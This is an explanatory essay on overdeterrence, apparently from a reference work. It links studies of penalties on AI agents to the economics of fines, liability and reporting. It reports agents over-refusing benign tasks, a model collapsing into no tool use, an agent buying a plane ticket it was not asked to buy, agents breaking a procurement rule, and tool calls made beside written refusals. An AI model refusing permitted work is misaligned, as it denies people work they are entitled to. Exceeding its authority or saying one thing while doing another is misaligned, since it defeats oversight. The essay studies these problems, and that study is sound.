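# When penalties for misbehaving AI agents deter legitimate activity

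## What is penalised when an AI agent misbehaves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, making payments or sending messages. When an agent takes a harmful or forbidden action, the penalty might be a lower score in training, a suspended account, a lost deposit or a lawsuit against the company behind the agent. Penalties can reduce misconduct, but they can also reduce the agent's useful work.

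In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) compared reward schemes for training a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to use software tools safely. In one scheme, a second AI model judged each finished attempt at a task and returned +1 if it was safe and −1 if it was unsafe. An unfinished attempt earned −0.5, and there was no reward for accomplishing the task. After training under this scheme, the model's average score on four tests of risky behaviour fell from 37.1 to 20.7, where lower is safer, but its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 68.4 to 0.

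The model broke down rather than learning to consider harmless requests and decline them. In most of the test cases it repeated text or issued no tool calls, and two further training runs ended the same way. The damage depended on the model. Under the same scheme, Qwen3-8B's risk score fell from 52.7 to 26.0, while its tool-use score dropped by less than five points.

Economists call it overdeterrence when penalties discourage legitimate activity whose value exceeds the harm the extra deterrence prevents. Lost work alone does not establish overdeterrence, since a penalty that prevents a great deal of harm is worth having even if it discourages a little useful work. The case of GLM-4.7-Flash is easier to judge than most, because an agent that cannot call tools has almost no value as an agent, and switching it off would have been even safer.

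Penalty systems also produce false positives, which penalise legitimate conduct or honest mistakes, and false negatives, which leave misconduct unpenalised. False positives are an obvious source of overdeterrence, but a regime can discourage legitimate work without them if people avoid anything that looks close to misconduct.

### Who bears the penalty

Several parties usually influence what an agent does. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent instead buys a non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld the authority to buy. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity,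 meaning a person, company or other legal body, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They also warn that a party may be held responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

A penalty can also be applied to the software, either in training or while it runs. That makes four possible targets, and deterrence means something different for each.

For a model in training, the penalty is a lower reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Deterrence here means a change in the model that makes the penalised behaviour rarer, whether or not the model anticipates the penalty. A bigger penalty does not always produce a bigger change. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8,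 and most attempts under hazardous conditions still ended in a violation. This is because their baseline training method, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts at the same task by their spread. If one attempt in a group of eight incurs a penalty and the other seven earn equal rewards, the penalised attempt gets a rescaled score of −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the size of the penalty. In groups with no violation, the penalty has no effect, and the attempts that skipped a safety check score best because they took fewer steps.

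A running agent can lose access to tools, lose standing in a marketplace, or be excluded from it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly matches human sanctions to reward penalties for agents that learn and operational restrictions for agents built on language models. A restriction can work without deterring anything, because an excluded agent cannot repeat the offence. A penalty deters only if the prospect of it changes what the agent does.

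It is uncertain whether a penalty will deter a language model that nobody has trained on it. The model loses nothing when a fine comes due, and the fine reaches it only as words in its instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, under a regulation that required certified vendors for large purchases. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400. A small fine made Gemini 3 Flash much less compliant, contrary to Gary Becker's economic model of crime, in which people weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment and a fine can only improve compliance. The model chose a certified vendor in 100% of trials when the instructions mentioned no fine, 34% when they mentioned a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, and 100% when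 the fine was $7,200 and an audit likely. When the instructions kept the large fine but described the rule as optional, it chose a certified vendor in only 18% of trials, although the fine still made the uncertified vendors more expensive on average. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the mandatory rule every time, with or without the small fine. Each condition had at most 25 trials, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, far too small to explain the changes in Gemini's results.

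Results from other experiments also differ from the human pattern. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that language models contributed less in a group contribution game once it included a punishment stage. It attributed the drop to the cost of the sanction, since the choice of wording ("fee" or "deduction") did not explain it. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most sanctioned agents soon offended again.

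The operator is the person or company that runs an agent and bears the financial penalties for its misbehaviour, usually the company that deployed it but sometimes the user. Operators can also lose a deposit or their right to take part. They respond by adding checks, restricting what the agent may do, turning away risky customers, or withdrawing, but the agent itself may not change.

Developers face fines and damages. To avoid them, a developer might test for longer, train the model differently, withhold a feature or stay out of a market. These choices have wider consequences than an operator's because they affect everyone who builds on the model.

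### Caution, lost work and instability

An agent that does less after a penalty may be behaving as it should. Its caution is justified if the risk, judged by what the agent or its operator could have known at the time, outweighed the benefit of acting.

Dong and colleagues built a test that makes this measurable. Every request in it is harmless, but each task has two hidden versions. In the safe version, acting immediately completes the task. In the risky version, which comes up in 12.4% of episodes on average, the same action is likely to cause irreversible damage. The request doesn't reveal which version the agent has, but the agent can find out by checking, at a small loss. Most checks find nothing and might seem wasted in a single episode, so the fair way to score them is over all episodes. If a check causes a loss of *c* and always averts damage that would cause a loss of *H*, checking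 is better on average when *c* is less than 0.124 × *H*, which means the loss from the damage is more than about eight times the loss from the check. Under those conditions, a penalty works as intended if it moves an agent from acting blindly to checking, but not if it makes the agent abandon the task after a check finds no danger.

To show that caution is justified, a study needs to find that harm falls without too much loss of useful work, compared with the same agents doing the same tasks without pressure to hold back. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison, although it tests instructions rather than penalties. Twelve models attempted 144 simulated tasks with vague, risky requests, once as normal and once with instructions to quit whenever they could not rule out harm. With the instructions, safety rose by an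 average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell further, from 1.16 to 0.85, and it quit 58% of the tasks. Because the tasks were risky by design, the results don't show how often the same instructions would make an agent quit a safe one.

Measuring the loss of useful activity requires tasks that are both permitted and safe. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmful tasks with benign ones that differ only in intent. Run as plain agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of either kind. With a safety prompt and a tool for refusing, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks, but GPT-4o also refused 19% of the benign ones and GPT-5 refused 24%. This set-up included no penalty, so over-refusal alone does not prove that a penalty caused it.

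*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, counts an over-refusal when an agent refuses an action the policy permits or imposes unsupported restrictions on it. *AgentBoundary* (2026) excludes ordinary failures of ability unless the record of the agent's steps shows that it misjudged a question of safety or permission. By that standard, the collapse of GLM-4.7-Flash was probably not over-refusal, but activity was still lost. When Loye and colleagues trained the same model on a more detailed reward that also scored helpfulness, its tool-use score rose to 71.0, which ties the loss to the simpler reward scheme. Its risk score fell to 28.2, a smaller gain in safety than the simpler scheme gave.

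An agent's text is a poor guide to its actions. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of the harmful tool calls made by seven models came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn, so a study that counts refusals in the text would misclassify them. The paper also trained models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B then stopped calling tools on harmless requests, while three other combinations of model and training recipe kept 95–99% of such calls.

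Comparisons between models are weaker evidence. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between a model's safety score and how often it refuses harmless requests. This correlation is consistent with overdeterrence, but the models differ in many ways besides their penalties, and it does not compare any model with a version trained without a penalty. *Blind Refusal* also raises a problem that a policy-based definition sets aside. An agent that refuses a request because a rule forbids it has refused correctly under the policy, even if the rule is absurd and legitimate work is left undone.

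Researchers can sometimes build the missing comparison into training. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform penalty on tool calls may suppress them on hard questions, where the model needs them. They therefore run some attempts at every question with the tools switched off, to test whether the model can answer without them, and reduce the penalty as a larger share of those attempts fails.

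Instability is a property of the system around the agents, so it cannot be detected from a single agent's record. In a computer network that needs most of its members online, one operator who disconnects to avoid a penalty does no noticeable harm. But if a large share of operators disconnect in the same hour, the network may stop working, even though each of them acted prudently. Evidence of instability therefore has to show how many members were online, how many left together, and how long the service took to recover. There must also be reason to think the disruption would have been smaller without the penalty, because networks can fail from software bugs too.

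### Why staking networks are informative

Much of the field evidence on automatic penalties comes from blockchains, which are shared transaction records with no central keeper. On a staking network, software-run participants called validators maintain the record by proposing and voting on blocks of transactions. Each validator has a stake, which is money or tokens locked as a deposit. In slashing, the network automatically destroys or confiscates part or all of the stake after the validator breaks a rule. The validator's operator bears the loss, as an agent's operator does.

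*Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveys the largest of these networks and gives two reasons why they rely on automatic penalties. No manager has the discretion to judge each case, and a faulty validator cannot be distinguished from a malicious one. False positives are therefore part of the design. On Ethereum, the largest staking network, the penalty for conflicting proposals or votes also grows when many other validators commit similar violations at about the same time, because one attacker could be running all of them under different names. An honest fault that affects many validators at once can look like such an attack.

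This makes the networks unusually good places to look for overdeterrence. The rules are explicit and penalties are recorded publicly, so researchers can count who is penalised and see what happens when a network changes its rules. Operators join by choice and can leave, although usually after a delay. Some staking networks have no automatic penalties, which allows a rough comparison, though the networks also differ in other ways. Operators who never joined for fear of a penalty do not appear in any of these records.

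Alston and colleagues expect AI agents to need their own penalty rules, and they foresee a similar difficulty in applying them, since it is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its discretion well. The parallel is limited because validator software does not learn from being slashed. People choose the software, set up the machines and decide whether to stay, so the slashing record is good evidence of how operators respond to automatic fines, but much weaker evidence of how a language model would.

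## When a penalty is too large: the economic model

The standard economic account of penalties comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). In Becker's model, offenders weigh their gain against the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If the penalty is 200 and the enforcer catches half of all offences, the expected penalty is 100, and only people who stand to gain more than 100 will offend.

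In the economic model, a penalty works like a price. It is meant to make offenders bear the harm they cause, and some offences may still go ahead. If every offence is detected, the right fine equals the harm. If only some are detected, the right fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. One of its examples is a firm that can either dump a pollutant or pay to transport it to a disposal site. Suppose that dumping does 500 of harm and that the regulator catches half of all cases. A fine of 1,000 then gives an expected fine of 500. The firm will dump only if proper disposal costs more than 500, in which case dumping is also the cheaper option for society.

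A fine above 1,000 would be too large even if no innocent party paid it, because some firms would spend 600 to prevent 500 of harm. Some economists object that gains from wrongdoing should not count as benefits. If they are right, the fine would not be too large for this reason, and the main danger of a large penalty is that it deters lawful conduct.

Becker's argument also implies that fines should be rare and large. Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing, since the public gains what the offender pays. An enforcer who halves the probability of detection and doubles the fine saves money on police and courts without changing the expected penalty, and can save more by repeating the step. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses, Becker finds that society loses least when the probability of detection is close to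 zero and the fine is high enough to make up for it. For Polinsky and Shavell, the fine should rise until it equals the offender's entire wealth.

Becker saw limits to this. Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, and judges or juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. Governments have often combined rare detection with modest fines instead. In 1995 the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax, so by Polinsky and Shavell's calculation a dollar of underpayment cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. They suspected that penalties in many areas were too small.

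### Adding false positives

Becker's formula contains only the harm and the probability of detection. It leaves out people who obey the rule and pay anyway. To include them, suppose that an operator has three options, with these average payoffs:

- Legitimate activity pays *m* − *fP*.
- Misconduct pays *m* + *g* − *dP*.
- Staying out pays 0.

Here *P* is the penalty, *m* is the profit from honest activity before penalties, and *g* is the extra gain from misconduct. The chance of a penalty is *d* for misconduct and *f* for legitimate activity, so *f* is the false positive rate.

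The operator prefers legitimate activity to misconduct if *m* − *fP* is at least *m* + *g* − *dP*. The *m* cancels, leaving (*d* − *f*)*P* ≥ *g*, so the penalty must be at least *g*/(*d* − *f*). Only the difference between *d* and *f* deters misconduct, because an honest operator also risks being penalized. Polinsky and Shavell derive the same lower limit in different notation.

The upper limit comes from the option to stay out. Honest activity must pay at least as well as doing nothing, a requirement that economists call the participation constraint. Here it means that *m* − *fP* is at least 0, so the penalty can be at most *m*/*f*. A workable penalty has to satisfy both conditions:

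*g*/(*d* − *f*) ≤ *P* ≤ *m*/*f*

Such a penalty exists only if *fg* ≤ *m*(*d* − *f*), or equivalently *f*/*d* ≤ *m*/(*m* + *g*). A business with thin margins and a strong temptation to cheat can therefore tolerate very few false positives.

For example, an operator might make a profit of 10 honestly and be able to gain an extra 40 from misconduct, while an enforcer penalises half of all misconduct.

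| Chance of a penalty for legitimate activity (*f*) | Smallest penalty that deters misconduct | Largest penalty that honest operators will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 83 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 105 | 83 |

As false positives become more common, the lower limit rises slowly and the upper limit falls quickly. At *f* = 0.1 the only workable penalty is 100, and at higher values of *f* no penalty works. In the last row, honest operators lose money once the penalty passes 83, but misconduct stays profitable until the penalty reaches 100. A penalty of 90 would drive out honest operators while cheats still made an average profit of 5.

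Becker's fine can be well above the workable range. If misconduct does 500 of harm, the fine is 500/0.5, or 1,000. With *f* = 0.02, an honest operator expects to pay 20 in wrongful penalties, more than its profit of 10, so it leaves. A penalty of 400 would also make misconduct unprofitable, but would leave the honest operator with an average profit of 2. The extra 600 drives out the honest operator without preventing any more harm.

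That conclusion assumes that everyone has the same gain from misconduct. If some operators could gain 300 rather than 40, a penalty of 400 would not stop them, and neither would any other penalty that honest operators could accept. The enforcer would have to weigh the harm those operators do against the honest work that a higher penalty would end. Becker's fine would stay within the upper limit if false positives were rare enough. The ratio *f*/*d* would have to be no more than *m* divided by the harm, which is 2% in this example, but the actual ratio is 4%.

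Fines that are large but rare do not necessarily deter legitimate activity. If the enforcer inspects half as often and false positives arise only during inspections, *d* and *f* both halve, both limits double, and a workable penalty exists in exactly the same cases as before. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that mistakes do not weaken the case for the largest possible fine when people are risk-neutral. The result changes if false positives occur independently of inspections, for example because a software fault triggers an automatic penalty however rarely anyone checks for misconduct. If *d* drops to 0.25 and *f* stays at 0.02, the lower limit rises to 174 and the upper limit remains 500.

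An enforcer can keep a large fine without losing honest operators by paying them a subsidy. Ivan Png proposed this in a 1986 article that Polinsky and Shavell summarise. Since false positives weaken deterrence, Png first raises the fine to the harm divided by *d* − *f*, about 1,042 in the example. The average honest operator then loses about 21 to wrongful penalties, so the enforcer pays everyone in the activity a subsidy of 21, which restores honest operators' average profit to 10. Cheats also collect the subsidy, but the fine still leaves them 500 worse off on average, which equals the harm they cause. If everyone is honest, the wrongful fines cover the subsidy. However, the enforcer must know *f*, and the subsidy may attract people who want only the money. Each honest operator also still has a 2% chance of losing 1,042.

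Society is not always worse off when penalties reduce lawful activity. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who obey a safety rule usually pay nothing for the harm they still cause. A driver whose car meets the emissions standard still pollutes with every mile, but has no reason to consider that pollution when deciding how far to drive. Such people do too much of the regulated activity, so a small risk of wrongful penalties might bring them closer to the right amount. The participation constraint shows when honest operators leave, but whether they should have stayed depends on the harm their lawful activity does.

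### Do wrongful penalties weaken deterrence?

In the lower limit, *g*/(*d* − *f*), raising the false positive rate by one percentage point weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering the detection rate by one point. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, credit this result to Png. A wrongful conviction makes honesty less rewarding, a wrongful acquittal makes crime more rewarding, and at the margin each moves the same number of people from compliance to crime.

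Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that this holds when a court is wrong about the act, as when it takes a lawful deal for a fraud, but not when it is wrong about who committed a real crime. Committing a crime does not remove the risk of being convicted of someone else's, so that risk is the same for the honest and the dishonest and has little influence on whether a person commits a crime. Lando's working paper gives the example of murder. A person who decides against killing someone need not fear a wrongful conviction for that murder, because there will be no body and no investigation.

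In the model, this means subtracting *fP* from the payoff of misconduct as well. The term then cancels, and the lower limit falls back to *g*/*d* (80 in the example), whatever the value of *f*. The upper limit stays the same. Honest operators may therefore still leave an activity that exposes them to penalties for other people's offences, even though deterrence is unharmed.

Garoupa and Rizzolli reject Lando's conclusion. There is good reason to doubt it even for mistakes about identity, because a court that convicts the wrong person usually stops looking for the right one, which lowers *d*. Lando accepts that such convictions can affect deterrence but expects the effect to be small and possibly positive. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, finds no consensus among economists and adds another problem: frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record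 less informative, so having one carries less stigma. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), Rizzolli and Stanca instead question the equal weighting. They show that if people dislike risk or losses, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, and they test this in the laboratory.

For penalties on AI agents, the answer depends on the kind of mistake the enforcer makes. If an automatic rule classifies a permitted action as forbidden, the mistake is about the act, and in that case Png's reasoning is hard to dispute. Blaming one operator for another's attack is a mistake about identity.

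### How much evidence to require

An enforcer can reduce false positives by demanding stronger evidence, but some guilty parties then go free, so *d* falls along with *f*. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), Kaplow works out where to set the evidence threshold under two models and gets very different answers.

In the simpler model, everyone chooses between a harmful act and a harmless one that has no value of its own. Wrongful penalties matter only because they make the harmless act less attractive. Both kinds of error therefore affect the same choice, and the best threshold is the one that maximizes *d* − *f*, regardless of the amount of harm.

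Kaplow's other model gives harmless acts a value and lets people forgo them for fear of a wrongful penalty. A company might drop a promotional price, for instance, because a competition authority could mistake it for an attempt to destroy a rival. Lowering the evidence threshold now has a benefit and a separate cost. The best threshold is the point where a further small change would make them equal:

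harmful acts deterred × (harm − offender's gain) = harmless acts lost × value of each

The offender's gain appears because Kaplow, like Becker, counts it as a benefit. The number of acts on each side depends on how many people are close to changing their minds and how often opportunities for harmless acts come up.

Suppose, using figures from the earlier example, that the harm and the penalty are both 500, *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.02. An offender who is undecided about a harmful act gains 250 from it, which equals the expected penalty, so deterring that offender is worth 500 − 250, or 250. A person who is undecided about a harmless act values it at 0.02 × 500, or 10. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if it discourages fewer than 25 harmless acts for each harmful one it prevents. Where lawful acts vastly outnumber offences, even a slightly lower threshold could fail that test.

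Courts applying the usual legal standards do not make this comparison. A civil court that asks whether guilt is more likely than not applies the same threshold to trivial and catastrophic harms. Kaplow concludes that this rule, like one requiring 75% or 95% certainty, gives the best result only by chance.

Kaplow also finds that the fear of discouraging innocent behaviour can be a reason for a larger penalty, because the enforcer can then demand better evidence and still deter misconduct. Suppose that a stricter threshold cuts *d* from 0.5 to 0.3 and *f* from 0.02 to 0.002. Becker's fine rises from 1,000 to 1,667, but an honest operator's average loss falls from 20, which ended the activity because it exceeded the profit of 10, to about 3, which leaves most of that profit. More inspections can also restore deterrence without loosening the evidence threshold, but they cost money.

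### Rules with uncertain boundaries

The model so far assumes that the operator knows which acts are legitimate. But many rules are vague, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, and people have to guess where a court will draw the line. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty can lead people to take too much care or too little, even when the court's errors are equally likely in either direction.

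One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Suppose a fire does 1,000 in damage and the best yearly risk of fire, given the cost of precautions, is 10%. At that level, cutting the risk by another percentage point would cost the railway 10 and prevent 10 in expected damage. The railway does not know the legal limit on this risk, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5% and 15%. If a court finds that the railway exceeded the limit, it must pay for all the expected damage.

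At a risk of 10%, the railway has a 50% chance of owing 100, so its expected bill is 50. At 9%, its chance of liability drops to 40% and the expected damage to 90, which makes the expected bill 36. The railway saves 14 by spending 10, so it takes more care than it should. Most of the saving comes from the higher chance of paying nothing.

The opposite happens if care does little to improve those odds. If the railway had an even chance of escaping liability whatever it did, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save it only 5, and it would take too little care. Calfee and Craswell's general result is that the outcome depends on the balance between the chance of escaping liability, which encourages too little care, and the chance to improve one's odds, which encourages too much.

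The usual formula divides the harm by the probability of punishment. In their analysis, this works when people have only two options, such as committing a murder or not. When conduct varies by degree and the fine is a fixed amount, the right fine is the extra harm from a small increase in risk, divided by the resulting increase in the probability of punishment. For the railway, one more percentage point of risk adds 10 to the harm and 10 percentage points to the chance of liability, so the fine should be 100. The usual formula gives 100/0.5, or 200. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, later compared several penalty regimes and found the usual formula generally wrong under two of them.

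Another remedy is to remove the jump in the penalty at the legal limit. If the railway pays only for the damage beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, it pays very little for a slight breach and has no reason to stay far from the limit. In Calfee and Craswell's model, this eliminates excessive care, but the railway still takes too little care because it sometimes escapes liability. Courts or regulators can also move the legal limit to offset excessive or insufficient care, although they would need to know which way people are erring and by how much.

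### Penalties that make misconduct worse

A severe penalty can also change which offence people commit. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler named the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a worse one "marginal deterrence". If the punishment for stealing $5 is the loss of a hand, a thief has no reason to stop at $5.

Suppose the enforcer catches half of all offences and cannot collect more than 200 from anyone. A minor offence brings the offender 120 and a serious one 180. If both carry the maximum penalty, the expected penalty for each is 100, so the offender gains 20 on average from the minor offence and 80 from the serious one. Cutting the penalty for the minor offence to 60 lowers its expected penalty to 30 and raises the average gain to 90, so the offender now prefers it to the serious offence.

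The lower penalty also makes the minor offence worth committing for someone who would gain only 50 from it. Polinsky and Shavell describe this as a conflict between marginal deterrence and deterrence in general. In their model with two offences, the best expected fine for the lesser one is below the harm it causes. They also give a reason for graduated penalties that applies even when offenders are not choosing between offences. A patrol or an audit detects many kinds of violation at once, so an enforcer who checks often enough to deter the worst offences already has a high chance of catching minor ones and can deter them with modest fines.

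Very large penalties may also go unused. Becker noted that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries provided the death penalty for less serious crimes, but courts seldom carried it out. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) starts from the requirement that a court convict only when it has no reasonable doubt, and argues that convictions become less likely as the penalty rises. The probability of a penalty therefore depends on its size, whereas the argument for rare, large fines treats the two as independent. If doubling a penalty from 200 to 400 reduced the chance of conviction from 50% to 20%, the expected penalty would fall from 100 to 80, and the larger penalty would deter less. Andreoni concludes that penalties should rise with the severity of the offence.

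Reluctance of this kind depends on someone having discretion. It also protects the innocent to some extent, since a court that demands more certainty before imposing a harsh penalty makes fewer wrongful convictions. An automatic penalty, such as slashing on a staking network, involves no such discretion. Increasing it doesn't make it less likely to be imposed, so it keeps its deterrent force, but it also takes more from anyone penalized by mistake.

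### Risk aversion and limited wealth

The upper limit *m*/*f* applies to operators who are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. Most people are risk averse and would give up some average income to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Risk-averse operators leave before their average profit reaches zero. For example, an operator might have wealth of 1,000 and satisfaction that grows with the logarithm of wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion. With an honest profit of 10 and a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty, this operator leaves once the penalty passes about 396, whereas a risk-neutral one stays until 500.

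Rare, large fines are worse for a risk-averse operator. If the chance of a wrongful penalty falls to 1%, the risk-neutral operator's limit doubles to 1,000, but the risk-averse operator's limit rises only to about 637. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine for risk-averse people is generally below the maximum. They add that people who obey the law often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing law-abiding people the risk can justify a much lower fine. Risk aversion also makes offenders easier to deter, another reason for a lower fine. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the tendency to take too much care when the boundaries of a rule are uncertain.

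Limited wealth can instead make a penalty too small, since nobody can pay more than they have. If the harm divided by the probability of detection exceeds an offender's wealth, even taking everything will not deter the offender enough. Unequal wealth makes this worse in a market where honest operators can leave. Suppose the fine is again 1,000, with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, but one company has assets of only 60 and can lose no more than that. Misconduct earns it an average of 20 and honesty only 8.8, so it cheats. An honest competitor that can pay the full fine expects to lose 10, so it leaves. The fine is too large for the honest competitor, but raising it would not affect the company that cheats, which already stands to lose all its assets if fined.

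*A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that when people differ in wealth, the best fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest people, and may be less than the wealth of most. If violations are detected often enough to deter people with little money, a fine can deter the rich without taking everything they have. Requiring a deposit in advance ensures that the fine can be paid, but it also ties up honest operators' funds.

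A penalty can be smaller if it is imposed for a dangerous act rather than for the harm that results. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A fine imposed only after a rupture would have to be $10 million, which the owner may not have. A $1 million fine for using the tank at all would deter just as well, if the enforcer always found such tanks. The smaller fine is easier to collect and less frightening to a risk-averse owner. But to set it correctly, the enforcer has to estimate the risk from a tank that has not failed, which can be harder than adding up the damage afterwards.

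## Doctors, banks and laboratory subjects under penalties

Patients may sue a doctor for missing a diagnosis, but few sue over an unnecessary scan. Doctors can therefore protect themselves by ordering tests, procedures, admissions and consultations of doubtful clinical value. This practice is known as defensive medicine, and in the economic model it is excessive care.

### Doctors and malpractice suits

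Defensive medicine is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue, so there is no comparison group. The US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families, is an exception. Active-duty patients could not sue over care that military doctors gave them on a base, but they could sue over care at a civilian hospital. Dependants and retirees could sue in either case.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the hospital care that active-duty patients received on base, where they could not sue, with the care they received off base, where they could. They then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places, to remove cost differences between the hospitals that affected everyone. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Most of the change came at the diagnosis stage.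 According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper, patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing.

A rival explanation is that sicker service members went to civilian hospitals. To address this, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of 15 base hospitals between 2003 and 2013, which pushed patients into civilian care whether or not they were unusually ill. For people who had lived within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure cut the chance of treatment at a military hospital by 23%. The online appendix to Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* also has results for urgent conditions, which leave patients little time to choose a hospital. The effect for these conditions was smaller, roughly 2 to 4%. When the sample included children and people over 60, the simple comparison gave 4 to 5%, but estimates based on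 changes in the distance to the nearest base hospital gave 10 to 13%. All these estimates have the same sign, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive".

The finding on outcomes matters just as much, because extra tests are wasteful only if they do little good. Deaths were rare in this fairly young and healthy group (0.47% within 90 days of admission), so a small decline in quality would be hard to detect. Unplanned readmissions were more common, at 4%, and also showed no sign of worse care. The military doctors were more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and doctors paid for each test might respond differently to the threat of a lawsuit. Congress has since changed the arrangement through a statute, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine*, that lets the Defense Secretary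 pay service members' malpractice claims.

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) found a similar effect in a much sicker population. They studied elderly Medicare patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, while some states were limiting malpractice liability. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, lowered medical spending by 5 to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Reforms that reduced the pressure only indirectly did not substantially affect spending.

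NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* adds that spending fell further for patients with the milder form of heart disease, as one would expect if defensive treatment is concentrated where the medical case for treatment is weakest. It also puts the cost of the extra care that liability induced at more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The care may therefore have done some good, and whether it was overdeterrence depends on how much one would pay for that benefit.

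Other researchers have not found the effect. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* describes the literature on state reforms as inconsistent: some studies found no difference in Medicare costs, and the size and direction of the estimated effect depend on how researchers measure the risk of being sued. A reform may also change the law without changing what doctors fear. This is less of a problem for the military comparison, which compares ordinary liability with no liability. For the same reason, that comparison is little help in estimating the effect of slightly raising or lowering an existing penalty.

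One of the most detailed assessments put defensive medicine at 2.8% of US health spending in 2008, or $55 billion. Even the higher estimates are well below the popular figure of a quarter, which the review *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* traces to estimates of all medical waste, of which defensive practice is only a part. The review also cites evidence that doctors who spend more face fewer malpractice claims. Doctors whose hospital care cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for those whose care cost $19,725. The doctors may have differed in other ways, but if extra spending does reduce claims, they have good reason to continue it even when their patients gain nothing.

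*The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, a 2026 analysis of Chinese court judgments, also reports that liability pressure leads doctors to provide more services under any payment system. It links defensive practice to a 2002 rule that shifted the burden of proof in malpractice cases from patients to hospitals. Under such a rule, a hospital that did nothing wrong but cannot prove it may lose the case, which raises the rate of false positives.

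### Banks that report too much

Banks must tell the authorities about customers who may be laundering money. In the United States, for example, they must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals can avoid that rule by splitting a deposit into smaller amounts, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files whenever it considers a transaction suspicious. The government left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around a definition.

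Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how fines can ruin a system in which banks report suspected money laundering. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that later proves to be laundering, but faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions that look less and less suspicious, until its reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

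As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions at a bank are laundering. The bank can check each transaction at a cost of 1 and file a report at a cost of 10. Its checks flag 80 of the 100 laundering transactions and, by mistake, 180 of the 900 lawful ones. If it reports only those 260, about 31% of its reports are correct, compared with 10% if it picked transactions at random.

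Of the 740 transactions without a flag, 20 are laundering. Suppose that investigators uncover 4% of the laundering that banks leave unreported. For each unflagged transaction, the bank then faces a 20/740 × 0.04 chance of a fine, or about 0.11%. This gives three ranges:

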